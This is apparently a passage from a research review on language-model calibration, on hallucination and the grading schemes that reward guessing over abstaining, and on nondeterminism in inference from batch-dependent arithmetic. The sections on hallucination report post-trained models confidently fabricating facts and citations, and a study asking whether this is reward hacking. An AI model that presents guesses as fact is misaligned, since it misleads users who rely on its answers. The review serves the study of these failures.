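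The largest models were well calibrated on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tests, and on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that were hard for them. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included five solved questions. There was no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-bench tasks, so the good results weren't confined to easy tasks.

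Replacing the last answer option with "none of the above" sharply reduced accuracy and worsened calibration on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose this option too rarely, and 20 solved examples in the prompt didn't help. To choose it correctly, a model has to judge whether each of the other options is true rather than only compare them. A direct true-or-false format worked better. The largest model was well calibrated in that format except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

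The model had more difficulty judging its own answers. The researchers had it propose an answer to an open question and then asked it whether that answer was true. Without examples in the prompt, the probability it assigned to "true" was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, calibration was reasonable.

OpenAI similarly reported in 2023 that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made its calibration worse. Kadavath and colleagues had also found poor calibration in a model trained on human preferences, but they largely corrected it on three sets of questions by raising the temperature to 2.5. With two options, this setting turns a probability of 97% into 80%. Since one temperature worked for all three sets, preference training had probably made the model's probabilities too extreme without destroying the information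 in them. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that a temperature change can't correct.

### From tokens to meanings

This view is harder to apply to open-ended questions. A model can word the same answer in different ways, and the answer's probability is split among those wordings, so the probability of any single token isn't the model's confidence in the answer.

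Calibration over tokens doesn't guarantee calibration over meanings, because it averages over tokens of every kind. For example, among the tokens to which a model gives a probability of 80%, one in ten might carry the factual content of an answer, while the rest affect only its phrasing. If the factual tokens are right 62% of the time and the others 82%, the average is exactly 80%. The model would then appear calibrated over tokens while being overconfident about facts by 18 percentage points.

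Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, propose how next-token training could produce calibration over meanings. They prove part of their argument and conjecture the rest.

They first group every possible answer text by meaning and add up the probabilities in each group. The group with the highest total is the model's answer, and its total is the model's confidence. This total is the agreement confidence that a very large number of runs at a temperature of 1 would give.

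The loss on a whole answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens, and it splits into two parts:

$$-\ln p(\text{text}) = -\ln p(\text{meaning}) - \ln p(\text{text} \mid \text{meaning})$$

Suppose the model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. A simple correction is to multiply the probability of every text in the top group by 0.64 on these questions, then rescale all probabilities to add up to one. This lowers the confidence to 60% without changing the relative probabilities of different phrasings. The problem then has only two outcomes, the top group and everything else, as at the start of this section, so the formula for avoidable loss gives a saving of about 0.023 per answer.

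Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its expected loss (their Theorem 7). The result holds for any model, any way of grouping the answers and any set of questions. They also prove an approximate version, which for log loss implies that the calibration error is at most the square root of half the largest reduction in expected loss that such an adjustment could achieve. For example, if no adjustment could lower the expected loss by more than 0.02 per answer, the calibration error would be at most 0.10.

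The next step assumes that pretraining has already given a base model every loss-reducing adjustment that it could easily learn. Earlier work proved a weaker statement, that minimizing the loss over slightly larger networks removes the gains that a small network could provide. The assumption is plausible, since developers watch the loss on text outside the training set and stop training before it rises. But it has to hold quite precisely. In the example, a 10-point calibration error adds only 0.023 to the loss per answer, and training on a huge mixture of text might leave an error that small uncorrected. The assumption also has to hold separately for each set of questions, because a model could have low loss on text in general and still have an uncorrected error on trivia.

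### Anticipating the answer

An adjustment is only an easy gain if the model can carry it out, and a model that writes one token at a time has to start adjusting at the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues derive the change that each token's probability would need:

$$p_{\text{new}}(\text{token}) \propto p(\text{token}) \times \left[1 + (a-1)\,g\right]$$

Here $a$ is the factor applied to the top group, 0.64 in the example, and $g$ is the probability that the answer will end up in the top group if this token comes next. Suppose the top group is "rise", answers beginning with "Higher" predict a rise 98% of the time, and answers beginning with "Wage" do so 20% of the time. The factor in square brackets is then 0.65 for "Higher" and 0.93 for "Wage". To apply the right factors, the model must have a good estimate of which group its answer will end up in before it has written anything.

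Given these estimates, a small additional computation is enough to make the adjustment (Theorem 10). The paper doesn't prove that training would find this computation, so the link from "easy to represent" to "easy to learn" remains a conjecture.

The resulting condition is that the model must be able to predict, from the question alone, how its answers would be distributed over the possible meanings. This doesn't require it to identify the right answer. The prediction is easy for "What is the capital of France?", but for a long arithmetic problem the model may be unable to predict which number it will reach until it has done the working.

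Nakkiran and colleagues drew three predictions from this. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Post-training that doesn't minimize log loss can break calibration, since the equivalence between calibration and low loss no longer applies. Chain of thought can also break it, because it is meant to reach answers the model couldn't have produced immediately.

### The experiments

To test the predictions, the researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, mainly from four families: Qwen, Google's Gemma, Mistral and Llama. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Every prompt contained five solved examples, which showed the model whether to reply with a word or short phrase, a full sentence or, for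 mathematics only, a chain of thought.

As in the Sem-ECE method, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning and compared agreement confidence with the accuracy of the most common answer. They measured calibration with a smoothed form of expected calibration error. For mathematics, software could usually extract the final results and compare them directly.

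| Model and type of answer | Result |
|---|---|
| Base model, direct answer | Well calibrated in nearly all cases |
| Base model, chain of thought | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned model, direct answer | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Instruction-tuned model, chain of thought | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct |

The result for base models is strong evidence for this view. Calibration was about equally good for short answers and full sentences, as expected if it concerns meaning rather than phrasing. It was also good in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and the researchers found no correlation between a base model's accuracy and its calibration error on direct answers. Small models made more mistakes, but their agreement confidence was correspondingly lower. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but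 they measured the probabilities of answer letters.

Base models were calibrated even on mathematics problems that they could rarely solve without writing out their working. If a model's answers are scattered over many numbers, the most common answer might appear in 10% of the runs, and a calibrated model will be right on about one in ten such problems. The uncertainty is then useful mainly as a sign that the answer shouldn't be trusted.

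### Post-training and preferences

Instruction-tuned models differ from base models in several ways, so Nakkiran and colleagues also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The first was the base model. The second was trained further on example answers, which still minimizes log loss. The third had this training followed by direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of answers that people or other models preferred relative to those they rejected. The preference-trained version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

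This fits the theory, which applies to training on example answers but not to training on preferences. It is a comparison within a single family, however, and other evidence is less favourable to training on examples. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, examined successive versions of Olmo 2, an open model whose developers published it after each stage of training. On TriviaQA, all of the post-training methods made calibration worse. They measured confidence by average token probability rather than by agreement, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other. In the abstract of the conference version of their paper, Nakkiran and colleagues blame instruction tuning in general for breaking calibration, where the earlier version named reinforcement learning. (Later evidence on reinforcement learning and reasoning is a subject of its own.)

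### Why reasoning made base models underconfident

Chain of thought made base models underconfident because agreement between runs was compared with the accuracy of the most common answer. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 60% of its runs on each of 100 problems, and its mistakes lead to many different wrong numbers. With 50 runs per problem, the right answer will almost always be the most common one, so accuracy is close to 100%, but agreement confidence is only 60%.

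A randomly chosen run is right 60% of the time, so 60% is the correct confidence for a reader who sees a single run. It is too low only for the majority answer. Whether agreement is an accurate confidence score therefore depends on which answer the reader uses.

The example also shows why training doesn't remove the gap. If the solutions in the training text always reach the right result, raising its probability from 60% to 100% would lower the loss by about 0.51 per solution, far more than the 0.023 in the earlier example. But a simple adjustment can't achieve this, because at the start of its reasoning the model can't predict which first steps will lead to the most common result.

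### Testing the mechanism with a small adapter

The results so far agree with the predictions, but they don't show that a model's ability to anticipate its answers is the cause. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this more directly on GSM8K. They attached a small adapter, a set of additional parameters, to each of five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They trained the adapter to produce the model's final answers immediately, including the wrong ones, in the same proportions as in 50 earlier runs. When those runs used chain-of-thought, the adapter had to give the final answers without the reasoning.

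With three types of answer, this gave 15 cases. The model was well calibrated where the adapter came close to its actual spread of answers. The adapter did badly, and calibration error was high, in the chain-of-thought runs and for the smallest model when it answered in full sentences.

A developer could use this test without an answer key to predict which kinds of questions a base model will be calibrated on. The results are suggestive but limited evidence for the mechanism. All 15 cases come from one model family and one set of problems, and much of the pattern is a contrast between reasoning and direct answers, which differ in other ways too. The smallest model's full-sentence answers are the most informative case, because the adapter failed and calibration was poor even without any chain of thought.

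### Limits

Calibration is an average over a set of questions. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on each of 200 questions, and is right on 90 of 100 about large companies and 50 of 100 about small ones. It is perfectly calibrated overall, but an investor who asks only about small companies will find it wrong half the time. Nakkiran and colleagues show that their argument extends to several groups of questions if the model can easily recognize which group a question belongs to. A model should be able to tell large companies from small ones, but recognizing companies whose accounts later turn out to be false would be much harder.

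For the same reason, calibration can't show whether a particular answer is right. It also doesn't prevent false statements, and some theorists argue that it makes some of them unavoidable in a base model.

Log loss also rewards a model for matching what people write, even when it is false. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect their result to hold on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because it doesn't resemble a typical sample of the training text. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA, but in their test the model could see the possible answers before choosing one.

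More generally, a model's calibration on one type of question can carry over poorly to another. In another experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, sampling 30 answers to each trivia question to measure how often it did. The predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions, but on other kinds of tasks they were often poorly calibrated, and mostly too low. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the Brier score was 0.43, considerably worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Adding LAMBADA and two other kinds of tasks to the training reduced the score to 0.11. These figures come from a specially trained predictor, not from the base model's own probabilities.

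A further, practical obstacle is that most people use post-trained models. The simpler version of *BaseCal* works around this by giving the assistant's answer to its base model and averaging the probabilities that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens. On TriviaQA, this reduced the calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.17 to 0.03 and that of Qwen2.5 7B from 0.34 to 0.11. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a related method that chooses a temperature by comparing an assistant with a base model, which can come from a different company. With Google's Gemma 3 12B as the base model, the method reduced the calibration error of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 21% to 7%, but it works only for multiple-choice questions.

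These corrections depend on how good the base model's own confidence is. On Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, Tan and colleagues reduced the same Llama model's calibration error from 0.45 to 0.25, which is still large. They averaged the probabilities of all tokens in each answer, including those that only affect its phrasing, so the remaining error is compatible with the claim that base models are calibrated over meanings. Measuring agreement instead would require sampling the base model many times for every question, which Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge limits the practical use of their measure.

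## The view that training and grading teach models to guess with confidence

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucinations result from the same training that makes base models calibrated. They argue that next-token prediction leads a base model to produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none, and that post-training fails to remove them because most tests reward guessing more than admitting ignorance. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. A revised version with added experiments, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*.

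### From judging statements to producing them

Kalai and colleagues show that a model which fits its training text well will still make errors. They limit the claim to such models because a model can avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything or by only copying out error-free training text, though either would make it a poor model of language. Their argument compares producing statements with an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid.

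They call this task Is-It-Valid. Half of the test statements are valid ones drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random from all plausible errors. The language model itself serves as the judge. If there are $|E|$ possible errors, a statement passes as valid when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. For any base model and error-free training text,

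$$\text{generation error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid statements and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. When there is a prompt, the counts refer to the possible replies to it.

Suppose a model has to give the birthdays of 100 people. It has learned 80 of the dates and gives each a probability of 100%. It has never seen the other 20, so it gives every date a probability of 1/365 for those people. Each question has 364 wrong replies and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". Since 1/365 is just below the cut-off of 1/364, the judge rejects every date for the 20 unknown people, including the right ones. It misses 20% of the valid statements, which make up half of the test, so its misclassification rate is 10%. With $\delta$ at zero, the bound is 20% minus 2/364, or 19.5%. The model's actual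 error rate is 19.9%.

The proof treats statements above and below the cut-off separately. An error above the cut-off has a probability of more than $1/|E|$ of appearing in the model's output but makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the Is-It-Valid test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the misclassification rate. Below the cut-off, the judge's mistakes are valid statements that it rejects. In the example, these make up 20% of the source text, and a calibrated model places the same share of its own output below the cut-off. Few valid statements fall there, and each has a low probability, so nearly all of that share consists of errors.

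### The calibration term

The term $\delta$ is the difference between the shares of the source text and of the model's output that lie above the cut-off. Both shares are 80% in the example, so $\delta$ is zero. If the model said "I don't know" about the 20 unknown people, it would make no errors. But all of its output would then lie above the cut-off, so $\delta$ would be 20 points and the bound would fall below zero. An error-free model is therefore possible, but its output no longer matches the text it learned from.

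Next-token prediction pushes $\delta$ towards zero because, if $\delta$ were not zero, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the log loss. It calibrates base models for much the same reason. A $\delta$ of zero is a weak requirement, since a model that gives every possible text the same probability meets it.

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues conclude that aligned models should be poorly calibrated, because they shouldn't hallucinate. They measure calibration here by $\delta$, which compares a model's output with its training text, not its confidence with its accuracy. So an assistant that says "I don't know" about 20 people can still attach accurate confidence to the 80 dates it gives.

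### Facts that appear once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's from another's. Alan Turing's method estimates the chance that the next item will be new as roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about a birthday that appears only once, then about 20% of further statements from the same source will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated base model will produce dates for these people too, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong, so it should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

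In this argument, the errors fall on birthdays the model never saw in training, since it may have memorized those it saw once. The exact theorem also subtracts a correction for chance, $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. The guaranteed error rate is therefore at least about 18% with 100 million examples and about 8% with one million.

The bound predicts few errors on facts that recur often, and models do rarely get a country's capital wrong. But it doesn't explain every hallucination. Books and articles usually appear in several places, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Models can also make errors because they lack a suitable method. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and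 correctly counted one.

### How a calibrated model states a falsehood

A model that gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365 is perfectly calibrated, because each date is right about once in 365 such questions. But the software draws only one date for the reply, and the text "15-06" does not show how improbable it was. A perfectly calibrated model can therefore still hallucinate, because calibration describes the probabilities rather than the single answer drawn from them.

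Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. The different answers suggest that the model's probability was spread over many dates, but a user who asked once would have seen only a specific, confident answer.

However, DeepSeek-V3 is an assistant and was allowed not to answer, so a theorem about base models can't explain why it answered anyway. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is inevitable only in base models. A program that looks up answers in a database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise responds "I don't know" would never hallucinate. They argue that assistants still hallucinate because of the way developers test them.

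### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore has an expected score of $p$. Guessing never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average whenever $p$ is above zero.

Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect on SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. Ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test was due to abstention rather than a lack of knowledge.

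Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by such scores. Kalai and colleagues checked how common right-or-wrong grading was in ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including the exam-style GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6. Ten benchmarks are a small sample, but the field concentrated on a few tests like these.

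Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this doesn't remove the incentive to guess. A model can answer every question wrong and still have a calibration error of zero if it states 0% confidence each time.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to deduct points for errors and to tell the model how many. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a chosen threshold. Answering is better than abstaining if

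$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$. Answering therefore raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. (The 2025 paper misprints this penalty as 2.)

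| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 ($t$ = 0.5) | Penalty 3 ($t$ = 0.75) | Penalty 9 ($t$ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |

A test can create the same incentive by awarding 1 for a right answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out that proper scoring rules are mixtures of such threshold scores. The Brier score is a simple case. If a model answers whenever its confidence $c$ exceeds $t$, its average score on a question over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

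$$\int_0^c y\,dt + \int_c^1 t\,dt = \frac{1 + y - (c-y)^2}{2}$$

where $y$ is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Among models of equal accuracy, the one with the best Brier score therefore has the best average. Unlike the Brier score, however, a threshold test doesn't require the model to state its confidence. It measures whether the model acts on it.

Researchers have long penalized errors, but they usually don't state the penalty in the prompt. Without that information, a model that abstains often scores best under some penalties, while one that guesses more scores best under others. When the prompt states the penalty, a single model can do best under all of them by adjusting how often it abstains.

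Kalai and colleagues tested how this would affect a simple method of reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Each score below is the average over SimpleQA's 4,326 questions.

| Model | Accuracy, without → with the check | Score under a stated penalty of 1, without → with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
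| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy and raised every model's score under the stated penalty. A developer who selects by accuracy would reject the check. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without it, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment demonstrates what each kind of grading rewards, but it can't show that grading caused these models to guess.

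### Whether grading is the main cause

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject this explanation. They argue that hallucination comes from the transformer, the network design behind most language models. In their view, a transformer continues patterns of words without representing the world, so it can't detect when it lacks a fact and has no internal basis for abstaining. They argue that rewarding "I don't know" would only teach it another phrase. As evidence, they cite their own experiments, in which an external program checked the model's claims against a structured database and blocked every false answer.

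Those experiments show that external checks can work, but they don't rule out other remedies. The claim that models have no usable uncertainty also conflicts with the calibration of base models and with the SimpleQA results, where GPT-5-mini could tell fairly well which questions to avoid. It was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. When told to guess, it answered about another 62% of the test's questions, but its overall accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points. It therefore got only about 9% of the additional questions right, assuming its other answers were as accurate as before.

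A more moderate view is that grading makes an existing problem worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* itself argues that hallucinations originate in pretraining and that grading explains only why they persist. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) likewise argues that theoretical limits and imperfect data make some hallucination inevitable, and that grading increases it.

Testing how much grading contributes requires separating incentive from ability. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to do this by putting 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open models at successive stages of training. Fabrication of citations rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Naboulsi had predicted that if rewards caused the rise, it would be largest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest. It wasn't, even after he added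 three more models to increase the chance of detecting the effect. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the base models. This fits the incentive explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that post-trained models follow instructions and so supply citations when asked. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and measuring the effect on fabrication.

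### Inside the decision to answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten post-trained models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions, some of which had no answer or lacked the necessary information. Before the model wrote anything, they took the highest score of any token that could begin an ordinary answer and subtracted the highest score of any token that could begin a phrase such as "I don't know". The sign of this difference, positive for answering and negative for abstaining, matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

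The difference was usually higher for answerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81. The models therefore had information about which questions they couldn't answer. But the difference was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

To find the cause, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each component of the network. They first tuned the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, then applied pressure to open them all and, separately, to close them all. The components that mattered were those whose gates resisted this pressure, a median of 5.2% of each network. Components that promoted answering were concentrated in earlier layers than those that promoted abstaining, so a preference for answering tended to build up before the latter took effect.

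Strengthening the abstention components up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but raised mistaken abstentions from 32% to 42%. Even a thousandfold increase didn't eliminate these answers. Strengthening the answering components tenfold almost eliminated mistaken abstentions. A small separate network that took the contributions of all these components as input made the correct decision 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the model, and cut mistaken abstentions to 13%.

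These results are evidence against Ackermann and Emanuilov's premise, because the models contained a signal for abstaining that they didn't fully use. Grading is only one possible cause of the imbalance, since Nguyen and colleagues didn't compare the models with their base versions. They also studied unanswerable questions, and a model may detect a missing document more easily than a date it has recalled incorrectly.

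### Whether models can follow a stated threshold

Users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers, and the right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about the weight limit of a lift. Kalai and colleagues accept both points but argue that stating a threshold makes a test fair even if the number is arbitrary, because every model is given the same rules.

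A more serious difficulty is that some models respond to the wording of the prompt but not to the threshold. Moon gave 1,000 short factual questions to 12 versions of open models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, increasing the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed the abstention rate, which fell by 0.8 points when it should have risen.

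Moon also gave the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. They still barely responded to the threshold. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model's abstentions are based on how likely it is to be right.

Larger models do better. The four commercial models in the *Nature* study abstained more as the threshold rose, though not enough to avoid negative scores. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that whether Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained depended on both its confidence and the threshold in its instructions. With no stated threshold, it tended to abstain only if its confidence was below about 39%.

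Software outside the model can also apply the threshold by withholding any answer whose confidence is too low. Raising the threshold then never produces more answers, but the confidence has to be calibrated for the questions being asked. Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another. At a threshold of 0.75, the result was worse than offering the models "I abstain" as a reply.

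### Retrieval and the adoption of new scoring

A search tool reduces hallucinations by supplying facts that the training text lacked. In terms of the bound, better information lowers the misclassification rate and therefore the minimum error rate. But, as Kalai and colleagues reply, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. Search also doesn't help with errors such as miscounted letters. Naboulsi cites fabrication rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools that search a database of cases before answering.

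Some developers and testers have begun to count errors separately. Kalai and colleagues point to the "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which adds a point for each right answer and deducts one for each wrong answer. This corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, though they suggest also stating the rule in the prompt. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a hallucination rate alongside accuracy for its AA-Omniscience benchmark. According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 set a record for accuracy on it in April 2026, at 57%, with a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. That rate is presumably a share of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, since it is too high to be a share of all questions. If so, the model answered about 38% of all questions wrongly, and with a penalty of three points for each wrong answer it would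 have scored lower than a model that never answered.

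## The view that variation between runs is an engineering fault that can be removed

Even at a temperature of 0, a model often produces different texts from the same input. Some engineers see this as a fault in the software that runs the model, with a specific cause they can remove. The best-known statement of this view is Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), by Horace He. The lab calls the usual tolerance of small numerical differences "defeatism".

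### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, so adding a tiny number to a huge one can lose the tiny one. In the calculation (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20, where 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros, the 0.1 is lost in the first sum and the result is 0. Doing the subtraction first, as in 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20), gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

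A language model computes each score by adding up long lists of numbers, usually at low precision. BF16, a common format for running models, uses only 16 bits per number. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which BF16 rounds to exactly 1. Between 16 and 32, the format can represent only multiples of 0.125.

### From server load to a different answer

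Rounding explains why adding numbers in a different order can change a score, but not why the order changes between runs. A common explanation is that a graphics processor (GPU) does many calculations at once and adds the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines Lab quoted Yuan and colleagues' version of this explanation as an example of an incomplete account.

As a counterexample, the lab multiplied the same two large tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time, although the GPU did many calculations at once. GPU programs can add results in the order they arrive, but the ones that compute a language model's output normally don't. A server that received exactly the same requests, grouped in the same way, would return exactly the same outputs.

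Each user controls only their own request, but servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Kernels, the GPU programs that do the arithmetic, divide the work differently for different batch sizes. When the batch is large, each part of the processor can add up complete rows of numbers. A small batch would leave some parts idle, so the kernel splits each row among several parts and then combines their subtotals.

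Suppose a row contains 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, and the processor keeps three significant digits. Adding from left to right gives 1,000, because each addition produces 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000. Splitting the row into two pairs gives subtotals of 1,000 and 8, and their sum of 1,008 rounds to 1,010. The exact answer is 1,012. The same row therefore gives a different result when a busier server changes how the numbers are grouped.

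Such a difference changes the text only if two tokens have almost equal scores. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave both words about 46.6%, with "have" slightly ahead. At temperature 0, the first run therefore continued with "know" and the second with "have". The gap in the first run corresponds to a score difference of about 0.125, or one BF16 step for scores between 16 and 32.

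One changed token then affects everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, almost no tokens matched position by position.

Other conditions vary besides batch size. A server may have stored part of a prompt from an earlier request, which changes how it groups the numbers when it computes the rest. Hosted services may also send successive requests to different GPUs, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). In the paper's two-week test, GPT-4.1 repeatedly received the single letter "x" as a prompt, and its token probabilities fluctuated between these identical requests.

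### The experiment and the fix

Thinking Machines Lab tested its explanation on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The responses included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the physicist's date of birth. For his birthplace, 992 responses continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, so this first difference was only in wording.

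The lab then replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, and all 1,000 texts were identical. A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. The lab made this change for normalization (which rescales a row of numbers), matrix multiplication, and attention (which combines information from earlier tokens). The other operations treat each number separately, so they have no order of addition to keep constant.

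When computing attention, a standard kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250 in one batch and into a different number of groups in another. The lab's version always uses groups of 256, with the remaining 232 tokens in the last group. The grouping then depends only on the length of the text, so the subtotals are the same in every batch.

This means the kernel cannot always use the fastest method. Generating 1,000 short texts with Qwen3-8B on one GPU took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the batch-invariant version, which the lab had not fully optimized.

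At temperatures above 0, identical text also requires identical random numbers. Setting a seed may not be enough, because a server that draws random numbers for a whole batch can give a request different numbers when the other requests in the batch change. Gond and colleagues describe how SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models, avoids this by calculating each request's random numbers from its own seed.

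### How much results vary

Atil and colleagues ran five models from 2023 and 2024 ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, with a temperature of 0 and a fixed seed. Accuracy on the same task differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs. GPT-4o gave the same final answer in all ten runs for only 50 of 100 college mathematics questions, and its full text was not identical across the ten runs for any of them. They also ran Llama 3 8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations, and its results were identical every time.

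Their other headline figure, a gap of up to 70%, is the difference between two hypothetical runs. In the better one, a question counts as right if any of the ten runs got it right. In the worse one, it counts as wrong if any run got it wrong. But some later papers, including *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), describe the figure as a gap between observed results.

Yuan and colleagues instead ran each model at a temperature of 0 on 12 computer setups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Across these setups, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points in BF16. The length of its answers to a given problem varied by about 9,000 tokens. The 9-point figure does not measure the difference between two runs on one machine.

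AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. If every answer were an independent coin toss, the standard deviation would be 9.1 points, so the model's score varied about as much as it would have with coin tosses. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1 point. The scores of the two models that didn't write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on AIME.

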